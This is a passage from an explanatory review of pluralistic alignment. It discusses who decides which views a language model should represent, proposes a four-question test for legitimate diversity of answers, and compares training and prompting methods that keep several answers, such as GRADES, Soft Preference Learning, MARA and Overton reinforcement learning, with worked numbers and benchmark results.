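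Critics argue that talk of pluralism can hide these decisions. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks what counts as "reasonable", and for whom. It argues that Overton pluralism reduces disagreement to a list of anonymous opinions, and proposes attaching views to social roles. In a dispute about treatment, a clinician, a hospital administrator and a patient advocate disagree partly because their institutions accept different kinds of justification. Labelling their views by role would tell a reader more, but someone must still choose which roles to include. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests making explicit that the set of supported views depends on the reference group, by allowing a separate set for each group instead of one universal set.

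Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that project managers and clients often decide which values annotators should prioritize. A dataset labeled by a thousand varied annotators can therefore reflect one company's instructions.

Political philosophers have had this argument about Rawls. In a 1994 review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Michael Sandel recalled Stephen Douglas, the American senator who wanted national politics to stay neutral on slavery for the sake of peace. Sandel asked how Rawls could oppose slavery without presupposing the kind of comprehensive moral view that his theory was meant to set aside. Rawls can reply that slavery fails the test of reciprocity, but that test assumes that everyone is free and equal, a moral commitment that many Americans of the 1850s rejected.

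According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls finds that commitment in the public political culture of democratic societies. This answer works less well for a language model, whose users live under many political cultures, some of them undemocratic. A developer who adopts it worldwide is taking a side, though that may well be the right thing to do.

None of this favours a return to one reference answer. A developer who stores only A has also chosen which views to include, and has included just one. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't settle whom or what a model should represent, and they ask developers to justify such choices. Outsiders can check some of these choices using a method by Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, described in *Coordinates of Capability*, that maps which political views a model will express and which it refuses to express. This reveals a range of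 permitted views that the developer may never have published.

### A test for legitimate diversity

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about an answer that training would remove.

1. **Has evidence settled the matter against it?** If so, the answer can go, however many people believe it. Other wordings, methods and proofs that reach the right result should stay.
2. **Would people still give it if they understood the question, paid attention and knew the relevant facts?** If not, the answer is probably a mistake. Clear test cases, repeated items and written explanations help to find out.
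3. **Could its supporters defend it to the people it affects, as equals?** If not, a model should be able to explain the view but has no duty to offer it as a recommendation.
4. **Would it be a good answer on its own for the person asking?** This matters most for advice and creative work, where a weak answer doesn't improve by being different.

An answer that passes the test is worth keeping, though not necessarily as often as people give it. It needs no minimum level of support to pass, because Mill's argument applies to a lone dissenter as much as to a 40% minority. Popularity matters only when the purpose is to represent a population.

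Many questions mix facts with values. Evidence can show whether compulsory voting raises turnout, but not whether higher turnout justifies a fine. A developer can separate the two parts and apply the first question only to the factual one. Scientific dissent is harder to handle because a new theory with some evidence behind it passes the first question if nobody has refuted it, and so do many theories that will turn out to be worthless. An answer can mention such a theory and state how little support it has, which is better than leaving it out or presenting it as equal to the established view.

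The labels for sexist comments are another difficult case. Annotators who were accurate on clear examples and consistent over time still set different thresholds for what counts as sexist, so their disagreement passes the second question. Whether it passes the third is less certain, because a permissive threshold harms the people whom the comments demean. A company that moderates comments eventually has to apply a single threshold, but it can still keep the disagreement in its training data, provided someone takes responsibility for choosing the threshold.

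Abortion exposes a gap in the test. The third question is whether people could defend a view to everyone it affects, but opponents of abortion count the fetus among those people and many supporters don't, so nobody can apply the question without first taking a side in the dispute. A developer has good reason to keep both views on abortion, since Rawls's burdens of judgment apply fully and an error in either direction would be grave.

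## Training and prompting methods that keep several answers

To get a model to give both of two legitimate answers, A and B, researchers have proposed changes to the stored answers, the training objective, the form of the reply and the prompt. These methods have different aims. If people split 60 to 40 between A and B, one method would have the model answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, another would have it give each answer half the time, and another would have it give both in a single reply.

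### Keeping several stored answers

Amin and colleagues propose GRADES, a method for choosing which answers to keep from a pool of candidates. It scores a set of answers by their quality and by how well they represent the whole pool. The method starts with the candidate that scores best alone, then repeatedly adds whichever candidate raises the set's score most.

GRADES measures representation with a *facility-location* score, which adds up each candidate's similarity to the closest answer in the selected set. Suppose a pool contains six versions of answer A and four of an opposing answer B. Two versions of the same answer have a similarity of 1, and two opposing answers have a similarity of 0.2. Ignoring quality, selecting one A scores 6 + 4 × 0.2 = 6.8, and selecting one B scores 4 + 6 × 0.2 = 5.2, so GRADES selects an A first. A second A would add nothing to the score, but a B would add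 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, so GRADES selects a B next.

If 60% of a population answers A and 40% answers B, two answers drawn at random will leave out B 36% of the time. GRADES keeps B in this example, but the model then trains on equal numbers of As and Bs. If the developer keeps only one answer, GRADES always picks A. Random selection is therefore better for reproducing a population's proportions, while GRADES is better for ensuring that a small set includes each kind of answer.

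The result also depends on the similarity measure. If two opposing essays about voting have a similarity of 0.9 because they share a vocabulary, adding B raises the score by only 0.4, and a small difference in quality could outweigh that gain. Amin and colleagues prove that the step-by-step choice reaches at least 63% of the best possible score, but they acknowledge that this helps only if the measure captures the differences that matter.

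On the Gold dataset, random selection gave the best fit to held-out answers, but selecting for both quality and coverage produced models whose answers came closest to the full set of held-out references. This takes modest extra work, since the developer has to score and compare candidates that often exist already. But language models wrote the Gold answers, so the experiment doesn't show that GRADES preserves human minority views.

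### Separating variety from the starting model

Under the usual preference-training objective, a 60/40 majority becomes 98/2 when β is 0.1, and raising β to prevent this also ties the model more closely to its starting point. Soft Preference Learning, which Slocum and colleagues propose, splits the KL penalty into two parts so that a developer can set them separately. Training then maximizes

expected reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy with the starting model

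Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers. Cross-entropy measures how improbable those answers are under the starting model. When α equals β, the two parts combine into the ordinary KL penalty. In general, the best model satisfies

trained odds of A = (starting odds)^(β/α) × (raters' odds)^(1/α)

The table applies this formula to the 60/40 question, with β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives A and B equally often.

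| α | α/β | Trained model gives A | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary penalty) | 1 | 98% | 1.03 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 88% | 1.26 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 73% | 1.64 |
| 1 | 10 | 60% | 1.92 |

The advantage of having two settings is clearer when the starting model is biased. If that model gives A 90% of the time, training with an ordinary penalty and β = 1 raises this to 93%. Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 and β = 0.1 instead lowers it from 90% to 65%, because the starting model has little influence.

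However, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with settings between the ordinary penalty and full proportionality, and they suggest that noise in the preference data may be one reason.

The α/β ratio works like a sampling temperature for whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities at every token, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. At a temperature of 1.4, a DPO model in the study began producing strings of non-words. Soft Preference Learning at a ratio of 2 added a similar amount of variety with much less damage. It offered a better trade-off than ordinary temperature in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure, and it beat three more refined sampling methods in six of the nine.

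The disadvantage appears when a user wants only one answer. The table shows the share of GSM8K school maths problems each model solved.

| Model | Easy problems, one attempt | Hard problems, at least one success in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 34.2% | 48.8% |
| DPO, temperature 1.1 | 26.4% | 54.1% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 | 24.3% | 58.3% |

The extra variety from Soft Preference Learning helped on hard problems, where a program could check many attempts, but it lowered scores by almost ten points on easy problems with a single attempt. With a filter that removes very unlikely tokens, however, DPO did better on the hard GSM8K problems, and Soft Preference Learning did better only on a more difficult set.

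Slocum and colleagues also tested models on 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online test of economic and social attitudes. Each model wrote 32 replies to each statement, and a judge model rated how strongly each reply agreed. At a ratio of 2, the ratings for a typical statement varied more than with DPO. This is evidence of a wider range of stances, but the researchers did not compare the replies with people's answers, and random stances would also have widened the range.

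### Making every good answer equally likely

Exact-match training leaves two correct answers in the ratio they had in the starting model, so a rare method stays rare. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, cancels the common answer's advantage. The developer sets a reward threshold for a good answer. Within each batch, the algorithm takes the good answer with the highest starting probability as an anchor, then gives every good answer the reward

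anchor's reward + β × ln(anchor's starting probability / answer's starting probability)

Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. At the optimum, the added term multiplies a rare answer's probability by the ratio of the anchor's original probability to that answer's, so all good answers become equally likely.

In the earlier example of counting the divisors of 196, ordinary training left a 95/5 split between two methods. If we treat each method as a single answer and set β to 0.1, MARA raises the reward for the rarer method from 1 to 1.29, which makes the split 50/50.

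MARA equalizes the probability of individual texts that score above a threshold, so if nine wordings of view A and one wording of view B pass, A still gets 90% of the probability. The method ignores how many people hold each view, and it does nothing for a view that scores just below the threshold. A mistaken answer that the reward model wrongly scores above the threshold also gets a bonus for being unusual, so the method needs a reliable reward model.

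In the earlier test with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs ended close to an even split. The results on creative questions were less clear. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training and 4.14 with MARA, a difference well within the margin of error. A version of MARA that measured the KL penalty in the opposite direction averaged 4.62. Neither version increased variety of meaning compared with ordinary training.

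GX-Chen and colleagues also used MARA to train models that design drug molecules. On one task, the number of different high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834 with the same number of evaluations, though the broader variety of structures barely changed. The method adds almost no computation, since it changes only a couple of lines in a standard algorithm. But it can't raise the reward of an answer that the model never samples.

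### Giving several answers in one reply

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses multi-answer reinforcement learning to train a model to reason once and then list several different answers. Each answer that matches a stored correct answer earns a point, and a separate reward discourages repetition.

This can protect a minority view even when the developer stores only one sampled reference per question. On the 60/40 question, a model that gives one answer scores highest, 0.60 on average, by always choosing A. A model that lists both A and B scores 1 every time. But if the developer selected the references by majority vote, B would never match, and the scoring would not favor it over any other second answer.

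A second version asks the model to state its confidence in each answer and subtracts a penalty equal to the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. The penalty is a proper scoring rule, so with sampled references the model does best by giving A a confidence of 0.6 and B 0.4. This would be a compact way to report how opinion divides, but Puri and colleagues didn't test the method on contested questions.

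An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained to list three answers on three kinds of task: medical diagnosis, trivia with some of the evidence removed, and short programs. The comparison model was trained to give one answer, and was either sampled three times or asked for three answers at once. The table gives the results for the version without confidence scores.

| Measure | Single-answer model, sampled three times | Single-answer model, asked for three | Multi-answer model |
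|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: correct answers per set | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Diagnosis: accuracy of one answer | 50% | 42% | 42% |
| Diagnosis: tokens per set | 1,191 | 695 | 677 |
| Trivia: correct answers per set | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Trivia: accuracy of one answer | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Trivia: tokens per set | 1,466 | 551 | 544 |
| Programs: correct answers per set | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
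| Programs: accuracy of one answer | 29% | 35% | 49% |
| Programs: tokens per set | 512 | 695 | 235 |

The model trained to give multiple answers found the most correct answers on every task. But prompting the single-answer model for three answers achieved more than half of the gain on trivia and almost all of the reduction in tokens on both diagnosis and trivia. Multi-answer training made a much larger difference when the task was writing programs. Its main drawback was in diagnosis, where the first answer listed was right less often than the single-answer model's only answer.

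Some of the variety in programs was also superficial. Puri and colleagues counted two programs as different if their syntax differed. In their example, two of the three programs check whether two numbers have the same number of digits by converting both to text and comparing the lengths. These two programs differ only in which intermediate values they store.

### Rewarding variants near the reference

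DARL, the method from Huang and colleagues mentioned earlier, keeps one answer per reply but gives the model some freedom to depart from the reference. It builds on RLPR, which rewards the average probability of the reference's tokens. With the default settings, the new reward is

0.99 × reference's average probability + 0.01 × gap

The gap is the reference's average probability minus that of the model's own answer. It adds to the reward only if it is positive and no more than a tenth of the reference's probability. Suppose the reference has an average probability of 0.80 and the model's own answer has 0.75. The gap of 0.05 is within the limit of 0.08, so it adds 0.0005 to a reward of 0.792. If the model's answer had a probability of 0.60, the gap of 0.20 would exceed the limit and add nothing.

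Huang and colleagues reason that if the model finds both answers probable after the same reasoning, they are likely to agree. The bonus is therefore meant to reward different wordings of the reference, not different views. As with RLPR, reasoning that leads to another view lowers the main part of the reward, which here has 99% of the weight.

On seven benchmarks of logic, programming and writing, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 46.5 with DARL and 37.0 with RLPR. On three of those benchmarks, RLPR averaged 52.8, Huang and colleagues' own training run without the bonus for variants averaged 59.2, and DARL averaged 62.6. The bonus therefore seems to explain only about a third of the gain over RLPR on those three. Training took about 45 hours on 32 large GPUs, and DARL still needs a reference answer for every prompt.

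### Rewarding coverage of views

The method in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* rewards a reply for the range of perspectives it contains. The model writes a list of perspectives and then a readable summary. A similarity model compares the list with a stored set of perspectives on the same situation. A listed perspective and a stored one match only if each is the other's closest counterpart and they are similar enough. This prevents one vague sentence from matching several stored perspectives.

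Suppose the developer has stored five perspectives on compulsory voting, and the model lists four. Three of them match stored perspectives, and the fourth repeats one of those three. The model's coverage is 3/5, and its uniqueness, the share of listed perspectives that are distinct, is 3/4. Coverage can contribute up to 1.5 to the reward, uniqueness up to 0.3 and correct formatting up to 0.2. When the researchers removed the uniqueness reward, the replies kept getting longer during training as the model added repetitive perspectives.

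The main test measured how often a reply adequately implied the stored perspectives, according to a separate classifier. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model passed on 16.5% of examples with an ordinary prompt and on 78.1% after training. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 reached 52.4% when the prompt asked for multiple perspectives. However, the test and the training examples came from the same dataset.

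The models ranked differently on OP-Bench, an outside benchmark of social and political questions. GPT-5.4 scored 0.441, the trained Qwen model 0.428, and the untrained Qwen model 0.337 when the prompt asked for multiple perspectives. Training therefore helped the small Qwen model on contested questions but didn't make it better than a strong model with a suitable prompt.

The stored perspectives are a more basic limitation. A language model wrote the originals, people reviewed them, and another model added more where a situation had fewer than five, although the paper calls them human. The researchers acknowledge that the data may favour majority values. A model can score full marks for coverage while omitting any view that isn't in the stored set. Every stored view also counts equally, so the reward doesn't train the model to indicate which views are common.

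### Prescribing how often each view appears

With *stance-distribution matching*, Dierking and colleagues let a developer specify the shares directly. The developer chooses a dimension of disagreement, such as individual choice against group loyalty, and sets how often answers should fall at each point along it. One judge model identifies the prompts that involve this dimension, and another rates the position of each sampled answer. Training then maximizes

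expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model) − λ × KL(views expressed ‖ target shares)

where λ sets the strength of the new penalty. The researchers prove that the best model's share for each view is proportional to

(share under ordinary training)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w, with w = λ / (β + λ)

On the 60/40 question, ordinary training with β = 0.1 leads the model to give A 98% of the time. If the target is 60% and λ is also 0.1, w is 0.5 and the model gives A about 90% of the time. With λ = 1, A's share falls to 68%. The penalty changes only how often each view appears. Within each view, the highest-scoring essay remains as dominant as before, so the model could still give everyone who hears the case for B the same essay.

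The practical version also relaxes the formula by pooling the ratings across all the prompts that involve a dimension, because measuring the shares separately for each prompt would take many samples. A model could therefore meet a 60/40 target by always taking one side on 60% of the questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural because it controls what users see across many conversations. But someone who asks only about compulsory voting might never see B, however often they ask.

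The evidence is preliminary. The researchers ran two experiments on the CDEval questions about everyday decisions. In each, they rewarded one side of one dimension and set target shares for another. The model moved towards the rewarded side, and its answers on the other dimension came closer to the target. They haven't yet tested whether the method preserves the model's ability to adopt a view on request. The method also adds computation, because two judge models rate prompts and answers during training.

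Someone also has to choose the target, because the mathematics does not determine it. A national survey, a survey of users and an even split would each produce a different model. Dierking and colleagues leave the choice to the developer and list it as a question for future work. If 90% of people in one country and 30% in another support A, no single target represents both countries. The judge models add a less visible choice, since they determine which prompts count as contested and which positions count as moderate. Publishing the target shares and the judges' instructions would at least let other people object to them.

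### Changing the prompt or adding other models

Some methods leave the trained model unchanged. One is *verbalized sampling*, from the paper in which Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured raters' taste for familiar text. The user asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five short stories instead of one, and a program can then draw one at random. Zhang and colleagues found that this raised variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one answer directly.

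The stated probabilities may contribute little to that gain. In a 2026 comparison, verbalized sampling did no better than asking for many answers at once. The experiment by Puri and colleagues also suggests that a plain request for a list accounts for much of the gain. When they asked their single-answer diagnosis model for three answers, 99% were different from one another, compared with 62% when they sampled it three times. Either prompt requires little beyond a longer output, but neither can produce a view that the model hasn't learned or never ranks highly enough to list.

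In *Modular Pluralism*, developers train several small models on text from different communities or perspectives, and a larger model uses their comments to answer. It can merge the comments into one balanced reply, follow the model for a community that the user names, or combine the models' probabilities to reflect a population. Developers can add a missing community without retraining the large model. However, every question requires running several models, and someone has to choose the communities.

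The results don't show a clear advantage for Modular Pluralism over a good prompt. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, it passed 54.4% of the examples in the main test, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 with a prompt for multiple perspectives. On OP-Bench it scored 0.389, well behind GPT-5.4's 0.441, although its largest component was a much smaller model. On VITAL, a benchmark of health questions that involve conflicting values, plain prompting did better than Modular Pluralism. The extra models may help only when they supply relevant information that the main model would otherwise leave out.

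### The kind of pluralism each method serves

Several of these methods increase variety without meeting any of the three definitions of pluralism. The table matches each method to the closest definition and lists the main material researchers tested it on.

| Method | Closest kind of pluralism | Main tests | Tested on contested values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADES | None exactly; covers the kinds of answer in a pool | Instructions and a simulation | No |
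| Soft Preference Learning | Distributional | Chat, maths, political statements | Yes, in a small test |
| MARA | None exactly; equalizes good answers | Numbers, creative questions, molecules | No |
| Multi-answer reinforcement learning | Overton, if the list covers all reasonable views | Diagnosis, trivia, programs | No |
| DARL | None; allows other wordings | Reasoning, programs, writing | No |
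| Overton reinforcement learning | Overton | Value-laden situations, social and political questions | Yes |
| Stance-distribution matching | Distributional, across many prompts | Everyday decisions that involve cultural values | Yes, in a preliminary test |
| Verbalized sampling | Distributional, if the probabilities are accurate | Creative writing, dialogue, open-ended questions | Not as its main test |
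| Modular Pluralism | All three, in different modes | Value-laden situations, opinion questions, health | Yes |

Steerable pluralism gets the least attention. Modular Pluralism addresses it directly, and the recognition training described earlier restored it in models that had learned to favour one side. The two-stage recipe for advice has a related aim, teaching a model when to comfort someone and when to challenge them. The other training methods mostly change what a model says by default, and better defaults don't guarantee that it will argue faithfully for a view on request.

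The new training objectives have also not been directly tested for proportional representation. Slocum and colleagues measured how widely political stances varied, and Dierking and colleagues measured movement towards a target they had chosen themselves, but neither compared the trained model with a real population. Skobelev and colleagues made that comparison and reached human levels of variety with ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of sampled survey answers. Developers who want a model to match a population should therefore try that simpler method before adopting a new objective.
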